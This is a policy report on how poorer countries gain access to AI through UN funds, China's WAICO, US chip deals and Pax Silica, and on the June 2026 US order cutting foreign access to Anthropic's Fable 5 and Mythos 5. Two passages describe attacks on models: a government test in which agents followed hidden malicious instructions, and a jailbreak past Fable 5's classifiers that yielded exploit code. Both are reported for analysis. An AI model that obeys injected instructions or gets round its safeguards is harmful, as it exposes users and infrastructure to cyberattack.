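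In the speeches reported by The Straits Times, speakers talked more about power than about particular products. The Congolese foreign minister objected to receiving standards that developing countries had little part in shaping, and wanted to prevent AI from reproducing the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, thought AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services, but feared that poor governance would leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere". Rahman said many delegations had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable when it causes harm.

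A say in making the rules could be worth more to these states than a one-off gift of access. States that buy nuclear technology learned this when the suppliers' group tightened its conditions without giving them a vote. But the leading states have more reason to refuse this than to refuse a gift, because they would have to give up some control rather than just money. President Trump also disputed the reason for negotiating. He called AI risks a "hoax" and told the Assembly that people were vastly exaggerating them.

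### Calls aimed at the companies

On 21 September, the same week, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked companies to test their models before release and let independent experts examine them. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined levels of capability.

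Twenty-two leaders supported the call at its launch, according to Hindustan Times (2026), including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent. By November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Safety Summit in Barbados*. Most of the governments behind it are therefore asking companies that other governments regulate to show restraint.

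The call's main offer to poorer countries is help with testing AI models. Its supporters want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating models, so that the gap in who benefits from AI does not widen. This would address the assessment gap, and suppliers have less reason to withhold such help than to withhold chips or model weights, because a laboratory that can find dangerous faults in a model makes the model's other users safer too. The need is large. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to digital incidents and low-income countries have six.

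French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Security differs in asking AI developers to sign alongside governments. Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to agree to the call's principles before they can sell in a country's market, a condition that resembles Love's proposal for pandemic products. But Macron's condition concerns security and includes no duty to supply poorer countries.

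### Bridgetown's shared processors

Barbados and the UN held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres also called on UN members to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks, and wanted them to develop it within a year.

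The hosts issued the call, so it has no list of signatories like New Delhi's. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that it was unclear who would formally join and that there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The United States had planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts, but attending a summit does not commit a government to its conclusions.

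The most concrete idea about access was a minimum amount of computing power for every country. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies provide it through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation for training and running AI. Sharing makes sense because a small country would leave its own chips idle much of the time. For example, five countries might each need 1,000 GPUs at their busiest but only 200 on average. If their busy periods fall at different times, a pool of perhaps 2,000 could serve all five, instead of the 5,000 that separate national centres would need.

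A pool also creates new dependencies. If a cyberattack hit the whole region, all five countries would want the GPUs at once, and the host might serve its own agencies first, as India did with vaccines in 2021. The members would need to agree in advance who has priority, and preferably spread the chips across more than one country. They would also need American permission for many of the most advanced chips. A pool would not include the best proprietary models unless their developers agreed to install copies. Its users could run open-weight models and adapt them to local languages, which would help with the usage gap and, to a smaller extent, the development gap.

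Nobody has yet said how much computing power the minimum would include. A few hundred GPUs would let a university train small models and run larger open ones. Serving millions of people every day would take many more, so a government could meet a vague minimum while most of its citizens noticed no difference.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to be able to shut off AI models, a form of control that these proposals overlook. Most debate about access concerns suppliers cutting off customers who want to continue. allAfrica (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, she said yes and argued that the buyer's right to stop must be "a condition of the sale". She also thought that a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

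A hospital that uses an API can already stop sending requests. A government would find it harder to stop a model that runs inside the software of many banks and ministries. A switch in Barbados also would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose where their models are used and to shut them down when a government asks. Mottley's two demands would cost a supplier little in normal times, which makes them easier to obtain than a share of its computing capacity. But a company facing unlimited liability might decline to sell in such a small market.

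### A fund with a target and no donors

The proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building is the only part of these texts with a sum of money attached. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the fund should pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" (published by the UN as *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He said the $3 billion target was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations soon. In November the target was still about $3 billion in initial commitments. The Bridgetown declaration named no donors, and none is known to have come forward in the days after the summit.

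The sum is large for a new UN programme but small for the task. It is about 0.6 per cent of the figure Guterres cited in July for the year's private investment. If the fund divided it equally among the 134 countries of the G-77, each would get roughly $22 million. At the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 chips, that would buy about 700 chips and leave nothing for buildings, electricity or staff. Limiting the fund to the 25 low-income countries would give each $120 million, enough for about 3,800 chips. By comparison, the plans for Japan's Noetra project include about 27,500 chips.

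The fund also could not pay for general access to frontier models for long. The whole $3 billion would buy 12.5 million people a one-year subscription to ChatGPT Plus at its 2025 price of $240 a year. Spending on training, testing and shared computing would last longer, which is a good reason for Guterres's priorities. With those priorities, even a fully funded scheme would leave most people in poor countries dependent on free products, open models or whatever access their governments could negotiate.

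Unlike the ozone fund, the proposed AI fund has no agreed scale for dividing the cost among donors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to raise the money.

The UN's network of capacity centres has advanced further. Governments nominate existing institutions to join it, and it is meant to share knowledge, encourage cooperation and open more training to developing countries. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July, although China also wants to found its own international AI organisation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) put the total in November at 27 centres in five regions.

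A government can join the network by lending the name and staff of an institute it already runs, which helps to explain why the network has members while the fund has no donors. The number of centres is therefore weak evidence of how much help a poor country will receive, and the number of engineers trained or models tested would be better. The UN scientific panel's brief for Bridgetown recommended that such centres test models in local languages, where they often perform worse and may be less safe.

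### Whether voluntary texts can lead to law

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the technology industry, dismissed the results of the New Delhi summit as generic promises. That criticism is largely right about access, because the frameworks are too vague for a poor country to plan around. Such promises may do harm if they let leaders claim progress while putting off the harder decisions about money.

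Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, was more positive. He thought it mattered that countries had made any commitments at all, and urged them to build on these with binding law. This has happened in other fields, such as outer space. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on space in 1963, and governments turned most of it into the Outer Space Treaty four years later.

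The space treaty made the declaration's language on sharing legally binding but hardly more precise. Its first article requires states to explore space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", a phrase close to the declaration's. This gave poorer countries no definite share of anything. A later Moon treaty called for the Moon's resources to be shared equitably, but few states joined, and none of the leading space powers did. If governments made the New Delhi Charter binding without changing its text, "access to foundational AI resources" would probably be just as imprecise.

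Russell was also mainly concerned with protecting people from unacceptable risks. A binding agreement based on these texts could therefore limit what companies build without giving other states any access. The Finnish-Norwegian call already has this imbalance, since it makes several specific requests of companies about testing but a much more general one on behalf of poorer countries.

So far, governments have delivered the parts of these promises that were cheap and that the UN could organise itself. Within two years of the Compact they set up a panel, held a dialogue and formed a network, but they have not financed the fund. States that want access could ask for small, specific commitments, such as a stated number of GPU hours for a regional pool or of trainee places at a testing laboratory. These would still have no legal force, but everyone could see whether the donor had delivered. Governments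 could make such offers in 2027 at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss AI summit in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December.

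## Competing offers of AI from China and the United States

Both leading states offer other countries access to AI, but neither has given the United Nations a firm promise of access. China mainly offers free models and training, and has founded an international organisation to promote cooperation on AI. The United States mainly sells chips and data centres to countries it has approved.

### China's plans and its companies' free models

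China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an AI capacity-building plan at the UN in September 2024 that promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. This is one of the few Chinese promises with both a number and a date. The rest of the plan covers cooperation on infrastructure, data and AI literacy but specifies no amounts. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of UN members that meets to share experience. The group gives China a regular audience in New York but has no power to require anyone to supply anything.

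Premier Li Qiang launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points include building data centres and power supplies, sharing open-source technology and helping the Global South gain real access to AI. The plan addresses all countries and sets no amount of help that China must provide, so a government that received nothing could not accuse China of breaking it.

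In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided equally among the 134 countries of the G-77, that would be about 37 places each, or seven or eight a year. A small country could staff a testing office with that many people if the courses were long and technical, but week-long seminars for officials would achieve much less.

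Chinese companies have delivered far more than these plans have. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it without paying. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models on similar terms. AI Singapore, a national research programme, had built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on American open models, but in 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, and it needed no treaty or permission from Beijing to do so.

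A free model still costs money to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $1.1 million in 2025. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve that cost, but anyone running the model would also need spare memory, electricity and engineers. Most users would therefore rent the model from a hosting company. They would still have more hosts to choose from than customers of a closed model, because any company with enough hardware can host public weights.

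China could also restrict foreign access to its models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites reports that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. A ban on downloads would cut foreign users off from newer versions.

China has less AI hardware to offer than the United States. A US official estimated in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. A year later, Graylin and Triolo, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, described an industry adapting to a shortage of computing power. Countries that accept Chinese chips can also face American pressure. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips for a national system, days after the United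 States warned that using such chips could break American export rules. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of the month, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

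That makes 37, but China counts 38 founding members. Another state may have signed later, or the figure of 29 may leave out China itself. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first signatories, and Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India also stayed out.

Signing such an agreement does not usually make a state a full party to it. China was the first to ratify, in early November. At a briefing, its foreign ministry then promised to keep working to make the organisation operational, focusing on practical cooperation with the Global South (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into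 force, but also as the date of Russia's decree, and may have confused the two.

The agreement's published aims are very general. The Chinese ministry's summary mentions international cooperation, "shared benefits" and the development of AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. The RCC, a communications body whose members include Russia and several other former Soviet states, gives a slightly fuller account. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective, and gives the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account includes a duty to supply models, chips or money.

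WAICO has a legal basis that the UN's declarations lack, but this has not yet made its offer of access any firmer. A treaty can create an organisation, give it a headquarters and let it hold meetings without requiring any member to share anything. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the agreement is legal in form, but its promises are very imprecise.

At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November, an Iranian official called for fair, affordable and non-discriminatory access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. He would have had less reason to ask for this if the agreement already guaranteed it. Iran also proposed a department for AI ethics, which suggests that members were still deciding what the organisation would do.

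WAICO could become more useful if its members agreed on a programme with a budget, as the ozone treaty's members did three years after signing. It could also matter without one. The Business Times opinion article argues that the organisation can influence how countries use AI without any formal authority. Technical standards are a likely route. If members adopt a testing standard that Chinese systems already meet, those systems will be easier for ministries to buy, and competitors will have to pay to adapt theirs.

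### American chips, by licence and by deal

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for purchases of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country could buy up to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, or more if it met security conditions or signed an agreement with Washington.

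The rule gave middle-tier countries no right to receive chips, but it did set out how many each could expect permission to buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it turned to individual licences and deals between governments. Countries with something to offer can get far more chips under this approach, but those with little to offer no longer have a published figure to plan around.

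President Trump created the American AI Exports Program with an order in July 2025. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to serve and the government help it needs, which may include loans, guarantees or technical assistance. In February 2026 the White House added a Tech Corps, which would send volunteers with technical skills to partner countries through the Peace Corps.

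The order's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. It sets no price or minimum supply, and buyers still need any licences that export controls require. Governments can lobby for a package but are not entitled to one. The companies choose the markets, so the programme will tend to favour countries that can pay, unless public finance makes a poorer one profitable.

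In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that includes an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times the old rule's limit for a three-year period. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates, so American companies would manage most of the computing power.

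The United Arab Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to tighten its rules against diverting technology. Very few states could afford such terms. At the 2025 price of an H100, half a million chips would cost about $16 billion, more than five times the UN's target for its AI fund.

Deliveries have been much smaller than the announcements. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had already shipped the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. It had recently received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later that month the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips each. An authorisation does not show that the chips have arrived, so Microsoft's figure of 21,500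 is the best evidence of chips in use.

Politics has continued to affect the terms of access. According to a mid-2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Washington relaxed chip controls for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. A concession made in return for political support could be withdrawn if that support ended.

The United States can also restrict who uses the chips after delivery. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule intended to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A Malaysian or Emirati data centre could therefore lose Chinese customers, even if its government wanted to keep them.

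### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors. India became the tenth to sign its founding declaration in February 2026, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). The coalition then grew, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity in June. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction.

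Fewer countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The State Department's list, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains the United States and nine partners: Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Totals can differ because some counts leave out the United States and others confuse this text with the June declaration. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) had been in the capped middle tier of the Biden rule.

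The declaration mainly concerns protecting sensitive technologies and the infrastructure that supports AI supply chains, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories regard both as essential to their security and affirm that protecting them is a shared endeavour. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage if they stole or acquired them. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on subjects that include the adoption of AI in key sectors and cooperation on supply chains.

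The text mentions access only in its preamble, which recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This acknowledges a goal but doesn't require anyone to supply anything. The text sets no quota and provides no arbitration or remedy for a partner that Washington refuses to supply. Its strongest language on enforcement only stresses the importance of cooperation. Israel's official account, in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, also treats preventing leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central aim.

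The declaration also doesn't mention the $250 million fund that American officials have proposed for Pax Silica, so partners have no claim to the money. If fully funded, the fund would be a twelfth of the UN's $3 billion target, and money for mines or ports would do little to help a hospital that wanted a frontier model.

A partner can still gain from membership. The working groups could warn it about new export rules before they take effect, give it a chance to influence them or help it obtain licences faster. The planned Pax Pass scheme would speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama. These benefits are most useful to countries that already make, buy or host hardware. Faster customs clearance for chips, for example, has little value to a country without data centres.

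The text's preamble also commits signatories to reducing "excessive dependencies" through diversified and trusted suppliers. Washington presumably means dependence on China, but the phrase doesn't exclude dependence on the United States, so an ally could also cite it to justify developing its own models or buying European ones.

### What each side supplies and gains

| Offer | What it supplies | Price | Conditions | Who can withdraw it | What the supplier gains |
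|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | Models that users can run and adapt | Free to download; hardware and staff cost extra | The licence, usually a permissive one | Nobody for existing copies; companies or Beijing for later models | Users, engineers familiar with its models, possible cloud sales |
| Chinese training and WAICO | Courses, meetings and work on standards | China offers the training as aid | Selection by China; membership for WAICO | China for courses; members for joint projects | Diplomatic support and influence over standards |
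| American chips and data centres | Computing power, often under American management | Commercial, sometimes with investment in the United States | Licences, security rules and limits on users | Washington for future supply; the operator for hosted services | Sales, investment and control over where chips go |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages from chips to applications | Commercial, possibly with public loans | Export rules and the terms of each package | Washington, the lenders or the companies | Markets and less use of Chinese AI |
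| Pax Silica | Coordination on supply chains and security | No published fee | Shared protection of technology and infrastructure | Any participant, since the declaration creates no duty to supply | Allied help in controlling technology |

The offers differ enough that many countries could use both. A government could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in its own data centre. Even if China then withheld its next model and the United States withheld further chips, the government could keep using the existing system until the hardware failed or the system became too outdated to use.

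China's free models also carry a security risk. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks than agents built on American frontier models. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and newer models may behave differently, so prospective users should repeat the test, though many of the countries that most need a free model have nobody who could do so.

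### Dependence and coercion

Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that benefit sharing can make recipients dependent and give suppliers leverage over them. Dennis and colleagues also treat coercion as a risk, since a government that relies on foreign AI for public services may give way on other matters to keep it. If a country's tax office and hospitals run on a supplier's systems, the supplier may be able to change the country's vote at the UN without cutting off access, by delaying a licence or hinting that it might not renew one.

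Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes how a country can gain power over a trading partner that depends more on the trade than it does. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but ending it would have hurt Bulgaria far more, so Germany could make demands. Hirschman's argument implies that generous terms can increase a supplier's power, because they give the buyer more to lose.

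*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two ways a state can exploit the central points of an international network: by collecting information that passes through them, or by denying others the use of them. A hosted AI service allows both, since a ministry's requests could reveal to the operator what its officials are working on, and the operator could cut off the ministry's access.

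China and the United States have both used supply restrictions to apply pressure. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China required export licences for several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers abroad had to halt production. The United States has restricted chip exports for years, and in June 2026 it also cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A state that relies on either country for AI services could lose access in a similar dispute.

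Chinese officials and academics deny that Beijing's help is a form of control. One interviewee in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* expected developing countries' ties to China to deepen as they adopted its models, infrastructure and technical standards, and compared this to a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University replied that China's concern about the digital divide was genuine, that its training could bring real benefits, and that it was far-fetched to see the help as an attempt to impose values. Both could be right, because a supplier gains leverage when its service is hard to replace, even if its intentions are good.

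### What a second supplier is worth

A state with two rival suppliers can still become dependent on one of them, although the usual reply to concerns about dependence is that such rivalry strengthens the buyer. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought Soviet-bloc weapons. The Soviet Union agreed to finance the dam two years later. Egypt got its dam, but it lost time and became more dependent on Moscow.

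A simple calculation shows when a second supplier helps. The loss from a cut-off is

L = A − O + s

As in the earlier model of joining a treaty, A is the value of the access and O is the value of the best alternative. The cost of switching, s, includes moving data, rewriting software and retraining staff. The figures are again illustrative:

| Situation | A | O | s | Loss from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
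| A weak open model is the only alternative | 100 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| A rival supplier is available | 100 | 85 | 30 | 45 |
| A rival is available and the system is easy to move | 100 | 85 | 5 | 20 |

Having a rival supplier reduces the loss from 70 to 45, and making the system portable reduces it by another 25. A government can do much of this work itself by keeping its data in common formats, writing software that works with several models, and occasionally testing whether a service runs on the alternative. The best opportunity to demand a long notice period before service ends is also in a contract signed while both suppliers are competing.

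Suppliers have reasons to prevent this. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company had agreed to remove Chinese equipment and had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. In the model, such a condition lowers O, because the buyer can no longer turn quickly to the rival. G42 gained better access to American technology but gave up part of its protection against losing it. Security concerns may justify the condition, since the US government does not want advanced chips in facilities that Chinese companies could reach, but the condition still makes the buyer more dependent.

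Some countries have kept both options open. Kazakhstan was a founding member of WAICO, and The National lists it among the participants in Pax Silica. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration although its national research programme had built on a Chinese model. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* interprets Brazil's membership as a hedge, because Brazil continues to seek Western technology and investment and is working on an AI law that follows the European Union's approach. These cases show that neither group has so far required exclusive membership, but they don't show that China or the United States would let a partner use the other's technology in sensitive systems.

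Competition also helps some buyers much more than others. China and the United States both want customers in the Gulf, India and Brazil, which have money, large populations or diplomatic weight. They may compete less for a small low-income country because its market is tiny. Such a country's best protection is probably open-weight models, which it can obtain even if neither supplier competes for it, and a regional computing pool to run them.

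The rivalry could also weaken. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Business Times piece describes as an attempt to set guardrails for their technology contest. Published accounts describe a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but do not mention access for third countries. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China has since invited the United States to join WAICO, while Tseng reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by criticising "exclusive groupings".

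Cooperation between China and the United States could make AI safer and reduce the pressure on other states to choose a side. But the two governments might also agree, for safety reasons, to bar companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Other states would then lose the only form of access that a supplier cannot take back, and they are not part of the talks where this could be decided.

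## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models

From 12 to 30 June 2026, the United States barred foreign nationals everywhere from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were then Anthropic's newest models. The order made no exception for allies. No agreement between governments covered the models, so the excluded states had no promise to invoke and could only lobby while Anthropic negotiated with the US Commerce Department.

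### Foreign access before the order

Anthropic had selected some foreign organisations to use its strongest models. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partners use a model called Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because the ability to find flaws can also help attackers. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

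On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, as well as vendors whose software many governments use. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. Eight are European (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. All 14 are friendly to the United States, and all except India are rich. Poorer countries could still benefit if a partner fixed software that they also used.

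Glasswing was a company programme. Anthropic chose the members after working with the US government and others, and its announcement gave no foreign government a right to continued access.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests for dangerous cybersecurity work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

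### The order of 12 June

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing "the Mythos or Fable models" to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French ministry, a Canadian on a work visa in Boston, Anthropic's own foreign staff and Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

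Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were unaffected. Foreign Glasswing partners may therefore have kept access to the older Mythos Preview, although Lutnick's wording could be read to cover that model too.

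Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

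The department had never used these powers this way. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software was not an export if no underlying technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked this power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to the whole world. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) still finds the legal basis plausible. Export law covers information needed to use controlled goods and software, and some of a model's answers might qualify. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls lasted only 18 days, far less time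 than courts usually need to settle such questions.

Other governments had little warning. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. A foreign official who read the order the following week could reasonably have concluded that Washington would not require licences for individual models.

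### Whether the security risk justified the order

Only Fable 5's safeguards kept its public users from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone found a reliable way around the safeguards, a hostile intelligence service could get those abilities by opening an account.

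Researchers at Amazon had found a partial way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's account and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". As Rozenshtein summarises that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

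There are good reasons to act quickly and broadly on such a report. An attack on a hospital or a power grid could do irreversible harm, while a company can restore access to a hosted model within a day. A ban limited to China and Russia would also have been easy to evade, because an intelligence service can open accounts through a front company in an allied country. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

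Anthropic replied that Amazon's supposed jailbreak was not a jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets past them may obtain only routine help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including several much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow findings, all developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

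Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has described its own evidence only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for a worldwide ban looks weak, although one known flaw in even strong safeguards might justify a short pause.

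The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The partners using that model already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards withheld, so the jailbreak gave them nothing new. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a dispute that began when Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its models.

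Foreign governments had to judge their position without knowing which account was right. If the problem was a technical fault, Anthropic could repair it and access would return, but better safeguards would not help if Washington objected to foreign companies having the model at all.

### The trusted-partners talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Several delegations raised the issue with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models, particularly to strengthen their cyber defences. A diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

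A scheme that gave access to companies would resemble Glasswing with formal American approval, and would favour countries with large software or infrastructure firms. A scheme that gave access to countries could also reach a small hospital or a town's water supplier, but the United States would have to trust each government to check its own users.

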